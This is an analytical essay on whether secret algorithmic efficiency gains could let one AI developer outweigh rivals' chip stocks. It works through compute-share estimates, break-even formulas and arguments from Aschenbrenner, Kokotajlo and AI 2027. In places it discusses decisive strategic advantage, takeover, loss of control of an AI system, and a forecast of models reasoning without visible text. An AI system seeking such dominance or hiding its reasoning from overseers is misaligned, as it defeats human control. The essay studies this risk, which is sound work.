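# Secret algorithmic efficiency and how far it can multiply an AI leader's computing power

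## Chips, efficiency and effective compute

Companies that build large AI models train and run them on specialised processors, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In the industry, "compute" means the work these chips do, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or the stock of chips itself. A developer's stock limits what it can build, but two developers with equal stocks can get quite different results if one knows better ways to train or run models. Some of these methods are published, but others stay inside the company that found them, and outsiders who count only its chips will then underestimate what it can do.

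How badly they will underestimate it is disputed. Some think private efficiency gains could put a developer with a modest share of the world's chips far ahead of rivals with more chips, especially once AI systems do most of its research. Others think that chips decide the outcome, or that useful methods reach competitors within months, before they can add up to much.

If a developer with a tenth of the world's chips used secret methods to get more usable computing power than everyone else combined, it could reach a dominant position, or lose control of an AI system that did. This could happen without any government or rival noticing it in the chip counts. The prospect has some basis in company plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share prospectus of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as making recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems)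 the core of its business.

### Counting chips and what they yield

Chips differ in power, so a plain count is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives every stock in its dataset *AI Chip Users* (2026) in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU that can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. To convert another chip, Epoch divides its peak rate by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A developer's compute share is its fraction of a stated total of H100-equivalents.

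The efficiency multiplier is the factor by which better methods or data cut the compute needed for a given result. If a lab can train on 1 million chips a model that would have taken 3 million with older methods, its multiplier is 3 relative to those methods. Effective compute is then:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

The lab in the example has the effective compute of 3 million chips. An efficiency multiplier needs a baseline, such as the methods of a certain year or a certain rival. The private multiplier is the part of a developer's efficiency multiplier that its rivals do not have, so its baseline is the rivals' current methods.

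Peak operation rates are only a rough guide to what hardware can do, even before differences in algorithms are considered. According to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6 times in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Agentic inference depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, reporting the same analysis in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gave Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips about 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the peak operations. A lab with many Blackwells can therefore serve more users than its H100-equivalents suggest without having any secret methods, and an outsider could easily mistake this hardware advantage for secret algorithmic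 efficiency.

### Experiments, final training runs and inference

A lab divides its chips among experiments, final training runs and inference. Most experiments are trial runs, at various scales, to find out which ideas are worth using in the next model, but the category also includes generating artificial training data. A final training run produces the model that the company releases. Inference means running finished models, mostly for customers but increasingly for the lab's own staff. Company accounts usually group experiments and final runs together as research and development (R&D).

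Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. These figures are approximate because they come from investor documents, seen by journalists, that included projections for the last quarter. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The same calculation gave 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their R&D spending when they went public. These percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the operations performed was probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

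The split affects what a secret method is worth. On these figures, final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. A method that only reduced the compute needed for final runs could free at most that 7%, leaving the company with about 8% more compute for its other work. The method would still multiply the effective compute of the run itself, which is the relevant measure if the contest is over who releases the strongest model. A method that produced the same knowledge from fewer experiments would apply to a far larger share of the spending.

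The split between R&D and inference also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving more to R&D the year before. Anthropic leaned further towards R&D in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill on serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Automated research would presumably shift the balance again. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI systems that take over AI research, a leading company uses 35% of its compute for large experiments, 20% for generating training data, and 5–10% for running the AI researchers themselves.

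### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch's estimates cover all the compute that five American developers had for research, training and inference at the end of December 2025. The share column shows each median as a fraction of a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
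| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. The intervals for the first two labs overlap so much that either could have been the larger.

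No developer publishes a list of its chips, so Epoch AI estimated the totals from indirect evidence, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out lab by lab. The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year resembled Nvidia's overall sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

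The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's estimate is not ideal evidence, and this one looks high given that Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. But one Amazon campus built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible once the chips Anthropic rents elsewhere are counted.

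Google and Meta pose a different difficulty, since both own far more chips than their AI labs use. Epoch took Google's fleet of about 5 million H100-equivalents, assumed that 69% of it was up and running, and assigned 46% of the running chips to DeepMind, with anything from a third to two-thirds possible. For Meta it assigned about half, the rest going largely to the systems that choose advertisements and posts, and Epoch AI itself describes that allocation as "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI's figure rests mainly on its two known sites near Memphis. (The documentation has a slightly higher median for it than the announcement, 635,000, which changes little.)

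The world's total AI compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. The count covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and omits smaller designers.

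Epoch AI's lab estimates, released on 3 September 2026, run only to December 2025 for all five labs, and the absolute numbers are already out of date. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. The labs' relative shares have also changed. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 after the Anthropic deal, nearly double its December level. These newer figures do not form a comparable set, so the December estimates remain the better basis for a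 calculation.

### The break-even multiplier

How large would a private multiplier have to be to make up for a small share? Let T be the total stock of chips, s the developer's share of it and m its private multiplier. The developer's effective compute is m × s × T. Everyone else together has (1 − s) × T, since their own methods are the baseline. The two are equal when

m = (1 − s) / s

The break-even multiplier is everyone else's chips divided by the developer's own. OpenAI had 1.743 million of the 16 million chips, so s = 0.109 and m = 8.2. It would have needed methods about 8 times as efficient as everyone else's to match the rest of the world's effective compute. The other four labs in the table had 4.384 million chips between them. Against those four alone, OpenAI's share was 0.284 and its break-even multiplier was 2.5.

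| Developer | Against all other chips | Against the other four labs | Against its largest single rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 12.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 15.1 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 25.0 | 9.0 | 2.8 |

All of these figures are calculated from the medians, so they are subject to the uncertainty in the chip counts. If the world total stays at 16 million and OpenAI's stock varies across its interval, OpenAI's first figure ranges from 6.3 to 11.8. If OpenAI's stock stays at the median and the world total varies between 12 and 20 million, that figure ranges from 5.9 to 10.5.

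A developer with a share s of the world's chips and a private efficiency multiplier m has m × s / (m × s + 1 − s) of the world's effective compute. With 11% of the world's chips, OpenAI would have had 20% of effective compute at a multiplier of 2, and 27% at a multiplier of 3. To hold 90%, a developer needs a multiplier nine times the break-even value, or about 74 for OpenAI.

### Why only the private part counts

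Efficiency gains that reach every developer equally don't change their shares of effective compute. Suppose published research makes every developer ten times as efficient over some period. OpenAI's effective compute rises tenfold, but so does everyone else's, so its share stays at 11%. If OpenAI improves twelvefold while the others improve tenfold, its private multiplier is 12/10, or 1.2, and its share rises to about 13%. Even a very fast yearly rate of software progress, the general fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, therefore doesn't show who is ahead.

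Rivals rarely all have the same methods. When their methods differ, the right baseline is the average of their efficiency multipliers, weighted by how much compute each has. A secret method therefore loses much of its value when even one large rival finds it. For example, if OpenAI alone had a method that triples efficiency, its multiplier of 3 would exceed the 2.5 it needs to match the other four labs. If DeepMind also had the method, the four rivals' weighted average would rise to 1.7, and OpenAI's private multiplier would fall to about 1.7, which is too low to match them.

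### Which rivals to count

The gap between 8.2 and 2.5 comes entirely from the choice of denominator, and the right choice depends on the question being asked. The world total fits the question of whether one developer could outmatch everyone else. It includes many chips that are not currently used for frontier AI, such as those that rank social-media posts, and their owners would have to redirect them before they could help compete with the leader. It also treats the rest of the world as a single team, but real competitors repeat one another's experiments. Their combined chips should therefore yield less research than the same number owned by one company, and the true break-even point against them may well be lower than the formula gives. The other leading labs are the better comparison for a race to build the most capable system.

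The private multiplier OpenAI would have needed to match a single rival depends on how much of that rival's compute is counted. OpenAI needed none to match the median estimate for DeepMind. If Google had given DeepMind all 3.4 million H100-equivalents that the whole company had running, OpenAI would have needed a multiplier of about 2. Ownership matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute while, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American technology companies own over 70% of the world's. Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents, which was just over 5% of the chips sold and less than OpenAI alone was using. That total excludes smuggled chips and any capacity they rented abroad.

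Shares of compute also change over time, and the break-even multiplier is sensitive to them. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those relative rates. They reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Their joint break-even multiplier against everyone else would fall from 4 to 1.5 and then to 0.25. With a multiplier of 0.25, the two companies could be a quarter as efficient as the rest of the world and still match its effective compute because they would have more chips.

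## The case that private efficiency gains can outweigh a modest chip share

On the chip counts for December 2025, OpenAI would have needed a private multiplier of 2.5 to match the other four leading American labs combined, and 8.2 to match the rest of the world. Several writers think that a lab could reach figures of this size or well beyond them. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Better methods multiply the computing power of whatever chips a developer has.
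2. One developer can find large improvements before its rivals do.
3. It can keep them private for long enough to benefit.
4. It can put the extra effective compute into research, and so find further improvements faster than its rivals.

### The evidence each premise needs

Better methods multiply chips by the definition of effective compute, so the open question is by how much. RAND, an American policy research organisation, reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. This figure is a field-wide average for training. Labs use most of their chips for other work, so the premise also needs evidence about experiments and inference.

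Fast algorithmic progress across the field doesn't show that one developer can get ahead of the others. Showing that requires comparing how much compute each developer needs, at the same moment, to get the same result. A lab with few chips is also at a disadvantage in finding improvements because it can run fewer experiments than its rivals, so it would have to choose them better.

The natural way to estimate how long a method stays secret is to look at past cases and measure how many months passed between one lab's use of a method and its rivals' use of it. These cases need to be separated from those in which rivals matched the result by using more chips, because those rivals caught up in capability without reducing the leader's private efficiency multiplier.

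Reinvestment is the most speculative premise. Without it, a lab could still hold a private multiplier, but only as large as its recent discoveries make it. Further growth depends on whether more effective compute and more AI researchers yield proportionately more discoveries or soon run into limits, such as the time experiments take.

### Aschenbrenner on algorithmic secrets

The best-known version of the case is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024). Its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, treats algorithmic improvements as multipliers on compute and estimates that they add about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which compounds to a factor of 100 over four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that methods at the end of 2027 would be 100 times as efficient as those behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with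 a range from 10 to 1,000. These figures exclude the gains from giving a finished model tools or more time to reason, which he thought might matter as much.

He also expected the labs' capabilities to diverge. Until a few years earlier, labs had published their best techniques, so they used similar methods, and differences between their models mostly reflected money and chips. By 2024 the leading labs had stopped doing so, and in his view nearly all important algorithmic progress happened inside them. He expected some labs to get stuck while others kept advancing, particularly because the supply of internet text for training was running out. A lab that knew how to get past that limit could keep improving its models. A rival without the method might gain little from ten times the chips, so a simple multiplier on computing power would understate the method's value.

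In *Lock Down the Labs*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets American labs would develop on the way to human-level AI could help China as much as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. On his trend, a year of algorithmic progress is also worth about a threefold increase in compute, so obtaining a year's worth of secrets would make up for the controls.

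The estimate of 10 to 100 depends on a long lead. At half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage takes four. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could protect their work. But his figures are for the gap between a few American labs and everyone else, especially China. They are of little use for estimating the gap between, for example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where a lead of several years would be much more surprising.

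He thought the labs guarded their secrets very badly. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, the labs kept them on cloud software that was easy to hack, and employees talked at parties. He predicted that unless this changed, the key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. So by his account the secrecy premise was false when he wrote, though he believed labs could make it true. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab needed the full details of any one breakthrough. He cited trading firms as a precedent. People in the business had told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms kept their advantages.

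Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and colleagues persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, and the German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. If he is right, withholding one measurement hurt the German project more than a shortage of equipment would have, but only because the Germans also made their own error.

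The reinvestment premise appears in *Situational Awareness*, in Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of what happens once AI systems can do AI research. He suggested that hundreds of millions of automated researchers might compress a decade of algorithmic progress, a factor of 100,000 or more, into one year. He argued that a lead of months could then be decisive. In his view, theft of the automated researcher would cancel such a lead at once, because a rival could run copies on its own chips.

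### Kokotajlo's argument from hoarded innovations

Aschenbrenner forecasts a very abrupt acceleration. Five years earlier, Kokotajlo (2019) asked in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* whether one project could get far ahead of the others even if progress were continuous and spread over many companies. For the sake of argument, he accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance at 30% or more that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it take over the world if it chose to.

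He argued from military history that at several points in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years before. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that the Germany of 1939 would have been a match for the whole world of 1910. No country ever led its contemporaries by 30 years, but one that did could have defeated them all. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it take between 3 years and about 4 months, so a lead of that length should be enough.

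Critics replied that a project could get so far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project publishes or hoards its discoveries and can use everything public plus its own hoard. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 60 private ones, and nine rivals have 40 private ones each. Together the rivals hold 360 private innovations, six times as many as the leader, but each rival can use only 1,040 innovations while the leader can use 1,060. If access to more innovations makes research faster, the leader's margin grows.

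The leader's margin grows only if its efficiency gains stay private while research speeds up. Kokotajlo's central assumption was that leaks and spying would increase much less than the pace of research, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments and use much the same internet. He said he was not particularly confident of this. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb.

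The advantage a leading lab gains from faster research depends on how long its discoveries stay secret. If the lab makes 100 private discoveries a year and each stays secret for six months, it holds about 50 at any time. If its research becomes ten times faster and secrets still last six months, it holds about 500. But if secrets then last only 18 days, it holds about 50 again, and the faster research has not increased its advantage.

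Hoarding also costs money, because a company can't sell innovations it hides. A lab can reduce this loss by selling the use of a model without publishing how it made it. Kokotajlo expected investors, parent companies or governments to fund a leading project for about five years, and he pointed out that DeepMind was losing its owner roughly a billion dollars a year.

He ended with a scenario in which the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner is one year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that he equated six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range is too high, because at 10 to 100 times the historical speed, six months correspond to 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

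### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in early 2021. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that none of his critics had found the mistake. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present position. When everyone innovates ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

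He explained it with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. This represents a world where every project keeps all its ideas secret. More realistically, he supposed, a leader might find 10% of its new ideas in-house and take 90% from public research. That is like a strong wind pushing both cars and supplying 90% of the leader's acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. This was a serious problem for the 2019 argument, which needed a lead of 0.3 to 3 years to last through the acceleration. Kokotajlo told a commenter that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

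He kept much of his original view, however. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, and that leads of this length were fairly common in technology. He thought leaks would lag behind research, though he no longer knew whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He also believed it would probably be enough for one corporation to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

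The flaw does less damage to the case about chip shares than to his argument about conquest, because a private multiplier depends on what the leader knows that its rivals don't, not on how quickly they could learn it. Suppose that 100 new ideas a year triple everyone's efficiency, and that the leader is 50 ideas ahead. It has a lead of six months and a private multiplier of 1.7. Research then becomes ten times faster, so the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public and 100 its own. If nothing leaks and the follower hides nothing, the leader is 150 ideas ahead after a year, and its private multiplier has risen to 5.2. Its lead has nevertheless shrunk to two months, because the follower now gains 900 public ideas a year.

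If the leader finds 30% of the ideas itself, as in the case Kokotajlo thought would probably suffice, it is 350 ideas ahead after the same year. Its lead in clock time is still six months, and its private multiplier is 47. Leaks greatly reduce these multipliers. If each secret lasts only six months, a leader that finds 10% of the ideas ends the year at 1.7, where it began, and one that finds 30% reaches 5.2.

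When a commenter suggested that decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said there was probably a better model along those lines, but he didn't work it out in the review.

### Private gains in AI 2027

Kokotajlo later led the team behind AI 2027, which shows how such a lead might develop month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. AI 2027 tracks the company's research with a progress multiplier. At 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 10 in June. OpenBrain keeps its best systems in-house to speed up its research, and they discover, among other things, a way for models to reason and remember without writing their thoughts as text.

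In July 2027 the other American companies release systems close to what OpenBrain had in January, so they are still about six months behind. In those six months, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress ran at 3 times the ordinary rate for two months, 4 times for three and 10 times for one, which adds up to about 28 months of ordinary progress. With efficiency tripling in each ordinary year, that is a 13-fold gain. If the rivals' methods were as far behind as their products, OpenBrain would have had a private efficiency multiplier well above the 8.2 that OpenAI needed in December 2025.

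The scenario is a forecast, so it can't confirm any of the four premises. It also isn't a clean example of methods outweighing chips, because OpenBrain has better methods and also builds the world's largest data centres. Chinese spies pass on its algorithmic methods for years, and in February 2027 they steal one of its main models. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, rates the protection of algorithmic secrets separately from that of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. A person can pass on many of the methods in conversation, but stealing the weights requires copying terabytes of data out of a data centre. OpenBrain's private gains therefore give it a much larger advantage over its American rivals than over China.

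### Pace multiplied by time

At its strongest, the case doesn't need a long lead or perfect secrecy. The size of the private multiplier depends on how fast the leader makes gains that its rivals lack, multiplied by how long those gains stay private. If private gains alone would raise the leader's efficiency by a factor g each year, and each gain reaches rivals after L years, then

private multiplier = g^L

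The table is based on an ordinary pace of a threefold gain per year for the whole field. Each row gives the leader's private pace as a multiple of that pace.

| Private pace, relative to the field's ordinary pace | Private for 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 27 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 16 | 243 | 59,000 |

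The top row resembles a world without much automation, in which one lab makes 30% of the field's progress and hides all of it. Even a full year of secrecy multiplies the lab's effective computing power by only 1.4, too little to make up for a modest chip share. At ten times the ordinary pace, a single month of secrecy multiplies it by 2.5, as much as OpenAI needed against the other four labs. Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in one year and OpenBrain's research in June 2027 would both be about this fast. A diffusion lag that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive if automated research greatly raised the leader's private pace and the lag did not shrink to match.

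The largest entries are not realistic, because they assume that the pace of progress lasts as long as the secrets are kept. Research this fast would soon use up the available improvements. *AI 2027* guesses that the cost of training a model of a given ability might halve only five to ten times before very fast research reached its limits, a total gain of 32-fold to about 1,000-fold. The formula also counts only the leader's net advantage, so if a rival found equally valuable secrets at the same pace, the private multiplier would stay at 1 however long either company kept its secrets.

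## The case that chips decide or that the gains spread too soon

Some sceptics of private efficiency gains doubt that a developer with few chips can find better methods than rivals with many. A lab that can afford more chips can also afford more experiments and researchers, and any trick that a small lab invents will work on a rich lab's hardware too. Others grant that efficiency gains are large but expect rivals to have them before they accumulate into a large advantage. A method that multiplies training efficiency by ten is of little use if it stays private for only three weeks and the next training run takes three months.

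### Three routes for a lab with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sets out the view that chips decide who leads. It looks at labs with about a tenth of the compute of frontier labs, mostly Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Such a lab can invent better methods, copy the frontier labs' methods, or train on the outputs of those labs' models, which is called distillation.

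A lab with little compute can take the lead only by inventing new methods. Copying and distillation help it catch up, which makes it easier to overtake later. Epoch AI asked whether each of these routes helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. If a technique helps both equally, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold.

Labs with little compute have some advantages as inventors. They have to economise, and they lose less when a risky idea fails, because a failed training run at a frontier lab wastes many times more compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to shrink the memory that models need while running, and a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that uses less compute. But most of a lab's compute goes on experiments, and labs with more compute can run more of them. Some innovations also save proportionally more compute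 in larger training runs. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is one example.

Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why OpenAI and Google produced modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and it expects them to keep innovating faster than poorer labs.

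This track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI and Google had the talent as well as the chips, and Epoch AI concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute. The 2025 paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that strict limits on compute might push labs towards innovations that take less compute to develop. It also says that testing an innovation at scale may take far more compute than the original work did, which would again favour labs with more compute.

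Copying is easier to document. Researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct methods from whatever is public, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try. A small academic team came fairly close to the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, before DeepMind published the details. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1.

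Epoch AI still doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. A lab that learned a rival's methods on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them the cost of research. Most importantly, frontier labs copy too. They read academic papers, study open-weight models, and hire from poorer institutions at least as readily as they lose staff to them.

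Distillation is the only route that clearly favours the lab with fewer resources, because it relies on a stronger model that someone else has already trained. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

Epoch AI concluded that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It described its evidence as limited and did not rule it out, particularly if there are more breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models. It also expects frontier labs to run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

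### The DeepSeek example

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is the obvious counterexample. It came close to o1 on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the usual reading of DeepSeek's success that same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3, the model underneath R1, to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models of the previous year. On those figures, a training cost one-eighth that of the American models would have been on trend. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American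 labs had.

Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, so his account isn't neutral. But if the chip report is right, DeepSeek had a third or half as many chips as its rivals, and it trained one model cheaply after others had shown that such a model was possible. Its example therefore doesn't show what a company with a tenth of its rivals' total compute can do.

Amodei also expected every lab that lacked DeepSeek's innovations to adopt them, and to spend the savings on more capable models rather than cut its budget. The richest labs would then apply the same methods to training runs costing billions of dollars.

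### A forecast from compute shares

*Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expects little change through 2027. It argues that a race depends on how much computing power a single project controls. It assumes that China would gather two-thirds of its chips into one national project, with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company would have 15–20%. The American company would therefore have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, and the forecast puts China three to six months behind through 2028.

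Epoch AI's more recent count suggests that this overstated China's position. Epoch found that Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Two-thirds of that would be about 670,000, and OpenAI alone was using 2.6 times as many.

The AI Futures Project also considered whether China could compensate with talent. In its model of automated research, a thousandfold increase in researchers, each as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers still need chips to test their ideas. It concluded that a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would hardly matter.

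That conclusion doesn't quite follow from the model's result. If each doubling of talent speeds up research by the same proportion, and a thousandfold increase speeds it up by a factor of 25, then a fourfold increase speeds it up by a factor of about 1.9. If the chip shortage worsens as the number of researchers grows, the first few doublings speed it up even more.

The project's other evidence is that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how to estimate each input's contribution from spending. If a lab divides its budget as efficiently as possible, and doubling every input doubles its research effort, then an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in effort from 1% more of that input. For OpenAI, that gain is about 0.86% for compute and 0.14% for staff. If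 those percentages held over large changes, four times the talent would multiply research effort by only 1.2, while ten times the compute would multiply it by 7.

These figures overstate the importance of chips, because OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers. If half the compute went to research, the factors would be 1.4 and 5.6. Chips would still matter much more, but a lab with exceptional researchers could offset a modest chip shortage.

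### Breakthroughs and smaller gaps

Those who believe in large private gains can reply that a tenfold gap is within reach of better methods. According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly discovers ways to improve training efficiency. Many of these discoveries multiply efficiency by about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. If the effects of the smaller ones multiplied cleanly, three discoveries worth a factor of 2 each and two worth 1.2 each would together multiply efficiency by about 11.5. However, only discoveries that rivals hadn't matched would count.

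The gaps in computing power between the five leading American labs are also much smaller than tenfold. The widest at the end of 2025 was 2.8-fold, between OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Differences in methods could plausibly outweigh gaps of that size. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 statistical study, found that developers differed by up to 61 times in the compute they needed for a given capability, although it attributed progress at the frontier mainly to compute.

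The argument that chips decide is also weak against the developer with the most chips, and no single rival clearly had more than OpenAI. If more experiments, better-paid researchers and larger training runs produce more discoveries, they should favour OpenAI over most of its rivals, though not by much over Google DeepMind, which had about as many chips. The argument is strongest against the idea that a small lab could overtake the leaders by ingenuity alone.

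### The access and performance effects

The other objection is that rivals soon get the same gains. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what happens when everyone does. They describe a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement has two consequences:

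- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance, so those who could already afford the best models can now train better ones.

The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

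Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls fourfold each year. A company with a fixed budget of $65 million can afford it in two years, and a group with $1 million can afford it in five. But after two years, a company that spends $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $16 billion at the start. It still has about 15 times the effective compute of the company with $65 million, so it should reach the next capability first.

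Fast diffusion therefore removes the leader's private multiplier but leaves its advantage in chips. It also limits how long one developer can be the only one with a given capability, which matters if that exclusivity is the worry.

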